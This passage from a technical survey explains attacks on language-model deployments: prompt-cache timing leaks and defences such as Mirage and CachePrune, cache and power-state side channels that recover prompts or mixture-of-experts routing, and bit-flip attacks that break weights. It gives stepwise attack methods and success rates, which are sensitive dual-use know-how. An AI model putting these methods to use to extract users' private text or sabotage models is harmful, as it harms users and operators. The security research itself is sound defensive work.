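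A relay also has the problem that the provider decides what counts as a separate customer. OpenAI creates additional organizations only on request, and Anthropic allows at most 100 workspaces per organization, so a relay with more customers than that has to let some share a workspace. Sun and colleagues propose that the relay attach a salt to every request, including retries and requests sent to a backup provider. The relay would compute the salt from the customer's verified identity and a secret key, so that customers can't forge one another's salts. With NewAPI and OpenAI, this eliminated cross-customer cache reads in all three trials and still let customers reuse their own entries. But OpenAI describes the field used for the salt as a routing aid and doesn't guarantee that it separates caches.

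With separate caches, a provider can't reuse text that many customers have in common, such as a system prompt. In one test by Yan and Zhang, separate caches raised the median time to first token of a 14-billion-parameter model by 44–46%. Sun and colleagues put public agent prompts before real conversations, replayed them, and estimated that full separation would raise the cost of input to 2.29–3.14 times the original.

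The operator can avoid most of this loss by sharing only the public opening of the prompt and adding the salt before the first private token. In the same replay, this raised the cost by 1.7–2.5%. Addagada calculated that a prompt with 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones would keep about 93% of the time saved by caching, but did not measure this. The operator has to know exactly where the public text ends, and personal details that software inserts into a template are not public.

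### Sharing only what seems safe

Other defences try to identify automatically which parts of a prompt can be shared between customers. SafeKV checks for sensitive content with fixed rules, then with a small language model, and finally with the main model if the result is still uncertain. Everything stays private until the check is complete.

SafeKV can protect only the secrets it detects. Its code is not public, so Pennas and colleagues built their own version and ran it on four collections of prompts. Their version protected about 97% of the prompts that contained secrets, but it missed indirect clues such as "I work in the only bakery in the city". The small language model took 1.8 seconds per prompt on average, and other customers couldn't reuse the text in the meantime. This delay did much less harm when the model had its own processor.

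Wu and colleagues' CachePrune system excludes individual sensitive tokens and shares the text around them. Ordinary prefix caching can't do this, because a match after a sensitive token would reveal that the token matched too. CachePrune instead looks for reusable passages anywhere in a prompt and recomputes about a quarter of their tokens to fit the new context. Compared with no sharing, it reduced TTFT from 797 to 273 milliseconds on questions about scientific papers and from 1,554 to 342 on meeting summaries. The recomputation is approximate, and answer quality fell slightly on two of three datasets, for example from 0.30 to 0.28 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer.

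A simulated attacker with unlimited guesses recovered none of the tokens that CachePrune had marked as sensitive. A language model guessing from the surrounding text recovered 2.2% of them exactly and 6.4% in meaning. But the same detector decided which tokens to protect and which ones counted as secrets in the test, so the test did not measure whether the attacker could recover secrets the detector missed. When Wu and colleagues deliberately removed some of the marks in a separate test, the attacker recovered more sensitive tokens. Their main example of sensitive content was personal identifiers, which made up 2.3% of what users wrote in one collection. Text without identifiers may also be sensitive, such as a question about an embarrassing illness.

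CacheSolidarity, which Sun and colleagues cite under the title *PrefixWall*, restricts reuse according to who uses a cache entry, regardless of its content. The server records which user created each entry and flags the entry when a second user reuses it. After that, users can reuse entries beyond the flagged one only if they created them. In the clinic example, the attacker's first guess of "asthma" would flag the end of the shared opening. The later guess of "epilepsy" could not reuse the victim's entry and would be as slow as the other guesses.

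CacheSolidarity still allows the attacker one guess. Pennas and colleagues estimate that a correct first guess would expose 3.2% of prompts with secrets. Overall, the system protected about 96%, slightly fewer than SafeKV. But an attacker who wants to confirm that someone sent a particular prompt needs only one guess, so CacheSolidarity stops them only if another user has already triggered a flag. In return, it kept the cache hit rate within 5–10% of unrestricted sharing on average.

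CacheSolidarity can also switch itself off when the server is so busy that hits and misses take about the same time. This is sensible if the attacker can only measure time, but a reported cached-token count reveals hits just as well on a busy server.

### Delaying replies to suspected guesses

Mirage, the system that Yan and Zhang propose, lets customers share the whole cache and delays replies only when someone seems to be guessing. An attacker who tests guesses has to send many different continuations of the same prefix. Mirage therefore keeps a score for each user and each sensitive prefix. With the default settings, the score after each request is

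new score = old score × 0.995ˢ + n

where s is the number of seconds since the previous request, and n is 1 if the continuation is new and 0 if it is a repeat. A score above 1 triggers the delay. The first continuation brings the score to 1 and gets a normal reply. A different one soon afterwards brings it to almost 2, and its reply is late whether or not it matches the cache. Emptying the cache doesn't reset the score, which Mirage stores separately.

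The delay applies to the whole reply:

eᵢ = aᵢ + max(0, τ − t)

Here aᵢ is when piece i of the reply is ready, eᵢ is when Mirage sends it, t is the actual TTFT and τ is the target TTFT. Suppose a cache hit produces pieces after 40, 60 and 80 milliseconds and the target is 150. Mirage delays each piece by 110 milliseconds, so the pieces leave after 150, 170 and 190. If it delayed only the first piece, the next ones would wait behind it and arrive in a burst, which would reveal the delay.

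The target must be long enough to cover slow misses as well. Mirage sets it longer than 97% of recent miss times, plus a margin. Yan and Zhang also tried imitating the natural spread of miss times, which reduced the average delay from 35 to 10 milliseconds. However, a classifier could still distinguish hits from misses with an AUC of 0.67. Mirage also shuffles replies to suspicious requests that arrive together, so their order reveals nothing.

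### How many guesses an attacker needs

Yan and Zhang justify counting continuations with a lower bound on the number of probes k:

k ≥ [H − h₂(ε) − ε log₂(M − 1)] / C

H is the uncertainty about the secret, in bits, M is the number of possible secrets, ε is the probability that the attacker's final answer is wrong, and C is the most information one probe can reveal. The term h₂(ε) is the uncertainty, in bits, of a yes-or-no event with probability ε. As ε approaches zero, both correction terms vanish and the bound becomes H / C. For example, a secret with 65,536 equally likely values has 16 bits. If each probe reveals at most one bit, it can at best halve the remaining possibilities, so the attacker needs at least 16 probes.

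Testing one candidate at a time usually reveals less than one bit per request. Sun and colleagues had to check 32 candidates to recover their 16 bits, not counting the control requests. However, an exact TTFT can reveal more than one bit, because it also shows how much of the prompt matched. This is why Mirage allows only one undelayed guess.

After that, Yan and Zhang estimate that each probe leaks at most 0.06 bits. If the free guess reveals one bit, a 16-bit secret needs at least

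1 + (16 − 1) / 0.06 = 251 probes

This number is based on the smallest model, where the classifier detected the remaining differences with an AUC of 0.53. On the 14-billion-parameter model, the AUC reached 0.63, which the same conversion turns into 0.26 bits per probe and a minimum of only 59 probes. The bound is also little reassurance if the secret has few possible values. With four equally likely diagnoses, an attacker who guesses without probing is right a quarter of the time.

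### What Mirage costs and leaves open

Yan and Zhang compared the defences on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. For the speed test, 64 users legitimately shared one sensitive prefix:

| Defence | Early Bird success | TTFT at 8 requests per second | TTFT at 16 requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4% | 86 ms | 542 ms |
| Separate caches | 1.0% | 88 ms | 1,858 ms |
| SafeKV | 0.5% | 88 ms | 1,777 ms |
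| Mirage | 0.0% | 91 ms | 611 ms |

On a busy server, Mirage is about three times as fast as the two defences that recompute the prefix for every user, because it waits instead, which uses no processor time. Across all three models, Mirage kept Early Bird and InputSnatch at or below 0.4% and OptiLeak at zero.

Mirage can delay legitimate users whose behaviour resembles an attack. In a test where all users shared a single score, it delayed 93% of legitimate requests, which raised their TTFT from 25 to 87 milliseconds. Giving each user a separate score removed these delays in a simulation, but a doctor who asks two different questions about the same patient record in quick succession would still trigger a delay. Separate scores also give an attacker another undelayed guess with every verified account, so they work best where accounts are hard to obtain.

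The researchers then assumed an attacker who knew every detail of Mirage's design but could not see its scores. This attacker took 20 measurements of each candidate and trained a classifier on them. The classifier's AUC was 0.96 without a defence and 0.53 with Mirage. For a classifier that also used the gaps between tokens, Mirage lowered the AUC from 0.99 to 0.56 on Llama 3.

An attacker could instead wait for the score to decay before each new guess. This succeeded 76.5% of the time in an idealized test that assumed the score returned to zero, the victim's entry never expired and the attacker's own guesses left no trace. Without these assumptions, it did no better than chance. Yan and Zhang argue that the victim's entry would normally disappear before the attacker had waited long enough. However, Pennas and colleagues report that some services keep entries for hours or days, and for those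 services this is less certain.

Mirage changes only the timing of replies. It does not cover attackers with privileged access, direct leaks of cache contents or model outputs, leakage through token counts, or hardware side channels such as processor caches. If the API still reports how many input tokens came from the cache, an attacker can ignore the delay and read that number, so an operator would have to hide the number or make it much less precise.

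### Caches that match by meaning

Some applications also use a semantic cache, which stores finished replies. It converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and if a new question is close enough to an old one, it returns the old reply without running the model. A hit saves the time needed to generate the whole reply, about 70 to 450 milliseconds in Yan and Zhang's tests. An attacker can get a hit without knowing the victim's exact words. Addagada reports that InputSnatch extracted between 43% and 100% of the content cached this way, depending on the area of law the questions concerned.

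A salt doesn't help when the cache matches similar questions instead of identical hashes, so the operator has to give each customer a separate index. As an alternative, Yan and Zhang adapted Mirage to score each user by how many different subjects they ask about in rapid succession. Rephrasing a question doesn't raise the score. In a test on a small collection of 40 medical topics, an attacker choosing the victim's topic from ten options was right 96–99% of the time without a defence and 4–13% of the time with the adapted Mirage, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

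## Timing attacks by a program on the same machine

An attacker who runs a program on the victim's machine can find out what the victim's program has recently used by timing reads from memory, because the two programs share the processor's cache. Unlike attacks on a shared prompt cache, this doesn't require an account or replies from the model.

### How one program detects another's memory use

A processor cache is a small, fast memory on the chip that holds copies of recently used data. It serves every running program, unlike the KV cache, which belongs to the language model's software. In *Spill The Beans*, Adiletta and Sunar (2025) measured about 100 processor cycles for a read from the cache and about 370 for one from main memory, a difference of 0.09 microseconds on a 3-gigahertz processor.

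The operating system keeps programs out of each other's private memory, but to save space it often stores only one copy of data that several programs may read, such as a file they have all opened. In an attack called flush+reload, a spy program removes a piece of this shared data from the cache, waits a moment and times how long it takes to read it again. A fast read means another program, the victim, used the data in the meantime. The spy could already read the data, so the only new information is when the victim used it.

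This is enough to recover encryption keys from ciphers that look up values in tables. In neural networks, an early target was the network's design. According to *GATEBLEED*, *Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2020) used cache timing to recover a network's architecture and hyperparameters, the settings its designer chose. More recent attacks try to recover users' text.

### One table row per token

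A language model first replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding, which it reads from a table with one row for every token in the vocabulary. If "asthma" is token 8,214 (an invented number), the model reads row 8,214 whenever the word comes up, and a spy program that detects activity in that row can identify the word. The reply leaks in the same way as the prompt, because the model feeds each token it generates back in to produce the next one.

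Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Said*, used this leak to eavesdrop on models that people run on their own computers, often for privacy. The victim installs an application that looks harmless. It needs no administrator rights and never contacts the model, but it must be able to read the model file. The attack also works when a graphics processor (GPU) does most of the computing, because the usual software runs the table lookup on the main processor (CPU).

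The spy misses some tokens and registers others that the model never used. During decode, tokens arrive at a steady rate, about one every 10 milliseconds in one test, so a gap of 20 milliseconds suggests a missed token, and a signal between two expected arrivals is probably false. Gao and colleagues trained a language model to use these timings and the surrounding words to fill in missed tokens and delete false ones. They made the training examples by adding artificial errors to ordinary text, so they needed no recordings from a victim.

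Prompts are harder to recover because the model looks up many tokens at almost the same moment during prefill, so the spy learns which words the prompt contains but not their order. For example, "The bank sued the client" and "The client sued the bank" look the same to the spy. A second language model then puts the words in order, using the reconstructed reply as a guide.

On a PC with an Intel 13900K processor and an NVIDIA 3060 GPU, the attack gave these averages across five models:

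| Measure | Replies | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Character-by-character similarity | 94.8% | 82.7% |
| Similarity in meaning | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| Similarity in meaning above 0.77 | 99.1% | 99.9% |

The paper's abstract has the two semantic similarity figures switched. The 0.77 threshold comes from a survey of 100 people, most of whom judged that reconstructions above it captured the private content.

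For prompts, this last measure is too lenient to show how much the prompt's own trace contributes. In a separate test, Gao and colleagues had the second model guess the prompt from the reply alone, and it still passed the threshold 95.8% of the time, compared with 99.7% when it also had the list of words. Character similarity differed more, at 55.2% without the list and 76.2% with it. The attack was less accurate on longer prompts, with character similarity falling to 32–34% for those of about 180 to 210 tokens.

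The leak is widespread in software for running models locally. In a small test with 20 samples, the attack succeeded against all ten programs examined when they ran on the CPU, and against nine when they used a GPU. The exception, Hugging Face's Transformers, did the table lookup on the GPU. The results were similar on two other Intel processors.

### Watching a few tokens instead of all of them

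Adiletta and Sunar attacked the same table on an Intel server processor with an NVIDIA 2070S GPU, but watched only selected rows. Their spy program checks these rows in turn, so with a longer list it takes longer to return to each row, and by then the model's other data may have pushed that row out of the cache. A list of about 200 tokens was the best compromise.

For ordinary English, they watched the most frequent tokens and recovered up to 40% of a reply in one pass. The 40% figure overstates what an eavesdropper would learn, because the watched tokens are largely words such as "and" and "the", which reveal little about the reply's subject.

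An API key, a random string that gives a program access to an account, is a better target. The keys in the experiment contained only digits and the letters a to f, so a fairly short list covered most of their tokens. One reply revealed 80–90% of a key on average. Recovering the whole key took 18 replies with a list of 200 tokens and nine with a list of 400, so the user would have to keep bringing the same key into the conversation.

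### Why the choice of experts identifies text

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called a router scores the experts in each layer for every token, and only the highest-scoring ones run. DeepSeek-V2 Lite, for example, has 64 experts in each of 26 layers and uses six per layer for each token. There are about 75 million ways to choose six experts from 64, so even one layer could in principle give every word its own combination.

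The router's choice depends on the token and its context. *MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared how often this model used each of its 1,664 experts for pairs of output tokens. Usage differed clearly for 333 experts between "I" and a semicolon, but for only 87 between the digits 1 and 2. The pattern of expert use therefore reflects some of a token's meaning as well as its identity.

Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, calculated how much information the choices could hold in gpt-oss-20b, which uses four of 32 experts in each of 24 layers:

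24 × log₂(35,960) ≈ 363 bits per token

Here 35,960 is the number of ways to choose four experts from 32. Some combinations are much more common than others, which lowers the limit to about 206 bits, and overlap between layers lowers it further. Much of the remaining information reflects context. But identifying one token from the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes only log₂(201,088) ≈ 17.6 bits, so the expert choices could still carry more than enough information to do it.

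They then trained two decoders to turn expert choices back into text. The first decoded each token separately and was right 63.1% of the time. The second, trained on 100 million tokens of web text, decoded 32 tokens together using context. It recovered 91.2% of tokens, or all but about three in each passage.

Nuriyev and Kulp assumed that the attacker already had the expert choices. They recorded the choices inside the model, for every layer and without errors, and did not measure any side channel. When they replaced some choices at random to imitate measurement errors, accuracy fell but the decoder still recovered some of the text. They did not test the decoder on a different model or measure its accuracy with some layers missing. Their result applies most directly to someone who legitimately sees the choices, such as the operator of one of several machines that run a model together. It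 also means that logs of expert choices need the same protection as logs of conversations.

### Inferring active experts from hardware signals

Ding and colleagues did measure the experts from outside. They used an AMD Threadripper Pro processor and an NVIDIA A6000 GPU, and developed two signals for each:

- During prefill, the model groups the prompt's tokens by expert, and an expert with more tokens takes longer on the CPU and uses more threads on the GPU. The spy measures the first through its own cache delays and reads the second from the GPU's performance counters, which record activity for programmers who want to speed up their code.
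- During decode, the spy clears traces of all the experts before each token and afterwards checks which ones the model has used again. On the CPU, these traces are pages of memory. On the GPU, they are entries in a cache that records where data is stored.

The attacker also needs a copy of the model to learn which experts go with which text. Collecting that information took about an hour for the prompt attack and 54 to 193 hours for the reply attack. On DeepSeek-V2 Lite, the results were:

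| Source of the expert data | Illness named in a prompt | Tokens of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded inside the model | 99.9% | 93.6% |
| CPU signals | 99.8% | 92.8% |
| GPU signals | 99.8% | 82.5% |

There were 116 possible illnesses, but the prompts were short health records that followed known templates. For short free-form prompts, accuracy was only 56.5% even with data recorded inside the model, though still far above the 0.9% expected from guessing. A small model with just four experts per layer leaked much less, at 9.5%.

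The reply attack works better when the decoder has been trained on the same subject as the reply. With expert data recorded inside the model, a decoder trained on medical answers recovered 91.5% of the tokens in other medical answers, while one trained on financial answers recovered 76%. When three additional processes ran the same model, the share of active experts that the spy identified correctly fell from 99.2% to 81.4% on the CPU and from 94.3% to 68.3% on the GPU. Ding and colleagues do not report how much of the text the attack could still recover with these errors. The spy must also stay synchronized with the victim's token generation, and on the CPU it has to share a core with the victim.

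Nuriyev and Kulp's better decoder would not carry over directly to this setting. It needs the set of experts that handled each token. The hardware signals provide this for replies, but for prompts they show only how many tokens each expert handled in total.

### Traces in an accelerator's power state

*GATEBLEED* exploits AMX, a unit for multiplying matrices in each core of recent Intel server processors. To save energy, the unit powers down in four stages the longer it stays idle. A multiplication takes about 50 cycles when the unit is fully on and about 20,000 cycles, or 10 microseconds, when it is fully off.

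A spy program that shares the core can therefore time a multiplication of its own to tell whether the model used the unit recently. The multiplication is fast if the model did, and slow if the unit has had time to power down. This timing difference is up to about 70 times as large as the difference between cached and uncached reads in *Spill The Beans*.

Padding early exits to take as long as the full path does not prevent the attack, because the matrix unit cools down during the wait but stays warm during real work. On a six-layer image classifier with such padding, the attack distinguished early exits from full runs with 99.72% accuracy.

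The attack can also show which expert ran, but only if the experts differ in size. The test model had two, one with 24 layers and one with fewer:

| Difference in depth | Correct identification |
|---|---|
| 8 layers or more | 100% |
| 6 layers | 96% |
| 4 layers | 82% |
| 3 layers | 69% |
| 2 layers | 46% |

The 46% figure is no better than guessing between two experts. In many mixture-of-experts models, including DeepSeek-V2 Lite, the experts in a layer are all the same size, so this version of the attack would reveal little about them.

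The third target is membership, that is, whether a particular record was in the training data. Networks tend to be more confident about examples they have trained on, so these examples more often leave at an early exit. The attacker submits the record and times the matrix unit afterwards. On a transformer with an exit halfway through its 24 layers, the attack recognized 78% of training records and wrongly flagged 16% of others. If one candidate record in a hundred was in the training data, the precision would be

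(0.78 × 0.01) / (0.78 × 0.01 + 0.16 × 0.99) ≈ 4.7%

A single positive result would thus be poor evidence that a company had used someone's private record.

The model was also small. A 2026 version of *GATEBLEED* labels it "billion-param", but the dimensions in the original paper imply only about 9 million weights outside the embedding table. The 2026 version describes the membership and expert results as upper bounds. It also reports 99% accuracy for membership on the image classifier, but the detailed results show accuracy that high only for detecting the exit.

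### What encrypted virtual machines hide

Cloud customers who don't trust the operator can rent a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's memory and prevents even the operator's software from reading it. Several AI companies use or are exploring such machines for private conversations. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues examined Intel's version, TDX, on three generations of server processor.

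Hornetz and colleagues assume a much stronger attacker than an ordinary spy program. The attacker is the operator, or someone who has taken over the operator's system, and controls when the virtual machine runs and how the host allocates memory. Their threat model excludes physical access and hardware faults such as Rowhammer, which can reveal stored weights as well as change them.

The encryption hides the contents of memory but not which parts the customer's software uses. Without decrypting anything, the host can temporarily block a 4-kilobyte page and be notified when the software next needs it, or use timing to tell whether a particular 64-byte piece of the customer's memory is in the processor cache. The power-saving delays that *GATEBLEED* measures are also visible from outside Intel's SGX enclaves, an older form of protected memory.

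Hornetz and colleagues used this kind of attack to recover prompts while the tokenizer was processing them. A tokenizer looks up pieces of the text in tables, so the memory locations it reads depend on what the user wrote. Tokenization usually runs on the CPU, even if the model runs on a protected GPU. Prompts reconstructed from a single recording were on average 91.5% similar to the originals for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% similar for Gemma 3.

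The test machines ran at fixed clock speeds to reduce timing noise. This requirement limits an operator less than an ordinary spy, because an operator controls the machine's settings. Intel excludes this kind of side channel from its security guarantees for TDX and leaves software developers to defend against it.

### Defences and their costs

The embedding attacks depend on memory that the spy and the model share. The model's software can avoid sharing by loading a private copy of the file. When Gao and colleagues tried this in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, loading took 17% longer, and memory use rose by nearly 32% when two or more copies of the model ran at once. The operator must also turn off the feature that merges identical pages of memory, or the operating system may recreate the shared copy. An alternative that uses less time and memory may be to let only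 approved programs share the file's memory, but Gao and colleagues found no local model software that did so.

Another way to isolate the model is to reserve part of the processor cache for it. Intel offers this on server processors but usually not on the consumer chips where people run local models. Moving the table lookup to the GPU also defeated Gao and colleagues' attack, but they expect that attacks on GPU caches could eventually get around this defense.

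A program with constant access patterns touches the same memory whatever the input is, so the spy learns nothing from its memory accesses. Hornetz and colleagues built a tokenizer on this principle and describe its overhead as acceptable. Hiding which experts a model runs adds much more overhead. In an example from *GATEBLEED*, a model normally runs two of 16 experts. Running all 16 and discarding the unwanted results would take up to eight times as long.

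Operators can also restrict the tools a spy uses. Blocking ordinary users from the GPU's performance counters would remove one of the four signals in *MoEcho*, and Ding and colleagues also suggest limiting precise timers and the ability to move memory pages out. They did not measure the overhead of any of these steps. Less precise timers would do little against *GATEBLEED* unless their resolution were as coarse as 10 microseconds, twice the 5 microseconds that Chrome allows. Three programs that look for suspicious processor activity detected *GATEBLEED* only 6–10% of the time.

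Preventing the power-state leak itself means controlling when the matrix unit powers down. *GATEBLEED* compares several policies:

| Policy for the matrix unit | Extra power | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| Always fully on | 12% | – |
| Held at the first power-saving stage | 8.1% | 2.5% |
| Held at the second stage | 5% | 11.1% |
| Always off between uses | – | 35% |
| Reset at each switch between programs, fewer than 10 switches per second | under 2% | under 2% |
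| The same reset, about 1,000 switches per second | 11.6% | 30% |

Resetting the unit whenever the core switches to another program ensures that the spy always finds it in the same state. On most machines, this defense has the lowest overhead. Lenovo released a firmware update in June 2024 that removes the deepest power-saving stages. According to the 2026 version of the paper, the update partly protects against attackers on the network, but a spy on the same core can still use the remaining stages to test whether a record was in the training data.

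## Why changing a few stored bits can break a network

An attacker who can change a network's stored weights can make it useless, sometimes with a single bit flip, whereas a side channel leaves the network unchanged. Yet networks tolerate a good deal of random damage. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) cites an image classifier that lost no more than 5% accuracy after random errors in 2,600 of its 2.5 million weights. The effect of a flip depends on which weight it hits, which bit of that weight it changes, and how the network stores its numbers.

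### One weight in different number formats

Floating point is a binary version of scientific notation. Each number has one sign bit, several exponent bits that set its size, and mantissa bits that hold its digits:

value = ± (1 + fraction) × 2^(stored exponent − bias)

The weight 0.02 equals 1.28 × 2⁻⁶. The 16-bit format has five exponent bits and a bias of 15, so it stores the exponent −6 as 9, or 01001 in binary. Flipping the first of these bits gives 11001, which is 25, and the weight becomes 1.28 × 2¹⁰, or about 1,311. In the 32-bit format, which has eight exponent bits, the same flip multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸ instead of 2¹⁶.

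| Bit flipped in 0.02 | 16-bit result | 32-bit result |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Highest exponent bit | about 1,311 | about 6.8 × 10³⁶ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Highest mantissa bit | about 0.028 | about 0.028 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | differs by 0.000015 | differs by 0.000000002 |

Many language models use bfloat16, another 16-bit format. As Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) point out in *TFL*, it keeps the exponent range of the 32-bit format, so the same flip again gives about 6.8 × 10³⁶.

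Nearly all weights lie between −2 and 2, where the highest exponent bit is 0, so flipping that bit almost always increases the weight's magnitude. If the weight is between 1 and 2, the flip sets every exponent bit to 1, a pattern reserved in floating point for infinity and "not a number". A weight of 1.5 becomes "not a number", and so does any sum that includes it.

Quantisation stores weights as low-precision numbers, such as 8-bit integers with a shared scale. The top bit of such an integer counts as −128:

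integer = −128b₇ + 64b₆ + 32b₅ + … + 2b₁ + b₀

With a scale of 0.002, the integer 5 (00000101) represents a weight of 0.010. Flipping the top bit gives −128 + 5 = −123, so the weight becomes −0.246. The scale usually maps the largest weight in a layer to 127, which here represents 0.254. A flip can therefore give a small weight the wrong sign and make it about as large as any other in the layer, but it can't make the weight millions of times larger.

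### From one neuron to the next layer

Suppose a neuron has inputs of 1, 0.5 and 2, weights of 0.02, 0.3 and −0.1, and a bias of 0.1. Its sum is

(0.02 × 1) + (0.3 × 0.5) + (−0.1 × 2) + 0.1 = 0.07

and ReLU leaves this positive number unchanged. If the first weight changes to −0.02, the activation falls to 0.03, which the next layer may barely notice. If it changes to 1,311, the activation is about 1,311. In the quantised example, where the first weight starts at 0.010, the flip lowers the sum from 0.06 to −0.196 and ReLU outputs zero.

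Every neuron in the next layer may use this activation. Suppose one multiplies it by 0.1 and another by −0.05. The 16-bit exponent flip changes the damaged neuron's contributions to their sums from 0.007 and −0.0035 to about 131 and −66. If the rest of each sum is only a few units in size, the first neuron is now always strongly active and the second always outputs zero. The later layers then receive nearly the same pattern for every image, so they can no longer distinguish the images. In the 32-bit format, the numbers may also exceed the largest value it can hold.

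The damage is much smaller if the original weight is −0.02 and the input is positive. The flip then makes the sum hugely negative, ReLU turns it into zero, and the network loses only that neuron's output.

### Single flips in floating-point networks

Hong and colleagues flipped bits one at a time in 19 image classifiers. They called a weight vulnerable if flipping a single one of its bits reduced the network's accuracy by more than a tenth. For small networks that recognize handwritten digits, they tested every bit of every weight. For five networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they tested only the highest exponent bit of 20,000 randomly chosen weights.

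In most of the networks, between 40% and 50% of the weights were vulnerable. The share was not higher because ReLU blocks most of the damage from negative weights. When Hong and colleagues replaced ReLU in one network with a function that lets negative values through, the vulnerable share rose from 50% to 99%. Only flips from 0 to 1 did serious damage, because a flip from 1 to 0 in the exponent makes a weight smaller.

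These faults were simulated, and even the paper's Rowhammer experiments used a database of flips recorded in 12 memory setups. The results still show that flipping a well-chosen bit is much more likely to do serious damage than flipping a random one. In VGG16, one of the ImageNet networks, 42.1% of the sampled weights were vulnerable to a flip of the highest exponent bit. If only that bit matters out of the 32 in each weight, flipping a random bit does serious damage about 1.3% of the time (42.1% / 32).

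Quantisation seemed to protect one small digit-recognition network from single bit flips. None of the 62,600 weights in the 8-bit version was vulnerable, compared with 49% in the floating-point version. The test did not cover larger networks or several flips at once.

### Searching for the most damaging bits

Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, showed that several well-chosen flips can break a quantised network. Their method uses the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and its gradient, which shows how steeply the loss rises or falls as each weight changes. For a small change,

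change in loss ≈ gradient × change in weight

Suppose the gradient for the weight of 0.010 is −3. Flipping its top bit changes the weight by −0.256, so the estimated increase in the loss is 0.768. Flipping the lowest bit changes the weight by 0.002, for an estimated change in the loss of 0.006. High bits of sensitive weights therefore rank highest, and the sign of the gradient shows which flips would raise the loss.

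The gradient is only a local estimate, so the search also tests the best candidates:

1. Run a small set of inputs through the network and rank the bits in each layer by gradient.
2. Flip the top-ranked bit in one layer, measure the loss and restore the bit. Do the same for every layer.
3. Keep the flip that raised the loss most.
4. Recompute the gradients for the damaged network and repeat.

The attacker needs the weights and some sample inputs, but not the training data or correct labels, because the search uses the undamaged network's outputs as the right answers. Rakin and colleagues ran the search in simulation on 8-bit ImageNet networks until accuracy fell below 0.2%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing. The table gives the median number of flips over five trials.

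| Network | Accuracy before | Stored bits | Flips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.1% | 489 million | 17 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.5% | 94 million | 13 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.1% | 174 million | 11 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 204 million | 11 |

By contrast, 100 random flips in the quantised ResNet-18 reduced its accuracy by less than one percentage point. The number of flips needed also depends on the sample inputs, and ranged from 8 to 31 over five trials on a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10.

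The damage also depends on which layer the flipped bits are in. In a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, 20 flips in the first layer reduced accuracy to 10%, the level of guessing, while 20 in the last layer left it at 85%. An error in the first layer passes through all the later layers and can grow as it does.

### Sign flips that need no data

An attacker may not need gradients at all. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, choose large weights in the early layers and flip their signs. A sign flip changes a weight w by −2w. In a fully trained network the gradient is close to zero, so the increase in the loss depends mainly on the curvature, which describes how quickly the loss rises as a weight moves away from its trained value:

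change in loss ≈ ½ × (2w)² × curvature = 2w² × curvature

If the curvature is similar for all weights in a layer, changing the largest weights does the most damage. The attacker can find them by reading the stored numbers, without running the network.

In simulation, two such flips reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet by 99.8%. Ten flips reduced accuracy by more than 60% in 43 of 48 image classifiers, including results from a slightly stronger version of the attack that runs the network once on random input. For many of these networks, flipping up to 100,000 random sign bits did not consistently reduce accuracy.

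How much a weight matters depends on its layer as well as its size. In ShuffleNetV2, flipping the largest weight in the whole network reduced accuracy by 0.13%, but flipping the largest in the first ten layers reduced it by 93.9%. Two flips in the same image filter can partly cancel each other out, so Galil and colleagues allow only one per filter.

Hong and colleagues had concluded that sign flips cannot do severe damage, since they change a typical weight by at most two. They did not test sign flips on their ImageNet networks, so the two findings are compatible.

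### Super weights in language models

Some language models depend heavily on a single weight. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one weight in Llama-7B to zero, and average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%. Removing the 7,000 largest other weights instead lowered the average only to 69.2%.

The 35.1% figure overstates how well the damaged model performed, because some tests offer only two options, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. On a test where the model has to supply the last word of a passage itself, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 0.5%.

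This "super weight" is in an early layer, in the output matrix of the feed-forward part. It amplifies an already large activation into an extremely large one. Skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output, then carry this value through the rest of the model almost unchanged. The super weight makes very common words less likely as the next token. For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its first choice was "the", at 9.0%. Restoring the large activation without the weight recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways.

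Yu and colleagues edited the weight directly and did not test bit flips, but a flip can have nearly the same effect. In the 32-bit format, changing the second-highest exponent bit of 0.02 from 1 to 0 divides the weight by 2⁶⁴, leaving it almost zero. Flips from 1 to 0 were harmless in the image classifiers that Hong and colleagues tested, but they could be serious in a model that relies on a single weight.

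*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) confirmed the effect in five models by zeroing the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed. OLMo-7B's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 9.6 to 42,024. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, so such a test can miss much of the damage.

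Subramanian and colleagues removed the largest weights from five other models and found no measurable effect, which shows that a large weight is not necessarily a super weight. These models may still have super weights, because the original method finds them through unusually large activations rather than the size of the weights.

### Attacks on whole language models

The gradient search takes a lot of memory and computation for large models. In *Invisible Hands*, Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimate that computing gradients for Llama 3 8B takes about 68 gigabytes of memory, and the search has to recompute them after every flip. *AttentionBreaker* (2024) avoids much of this work by first narrowing the search to sensitive weights and then using GenBFA, an evolutionary algorithm that repeatedly varies and selects sets of bits. *SBFA* (2025) looks for a single critical bit by estimating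 the impact of each flip.

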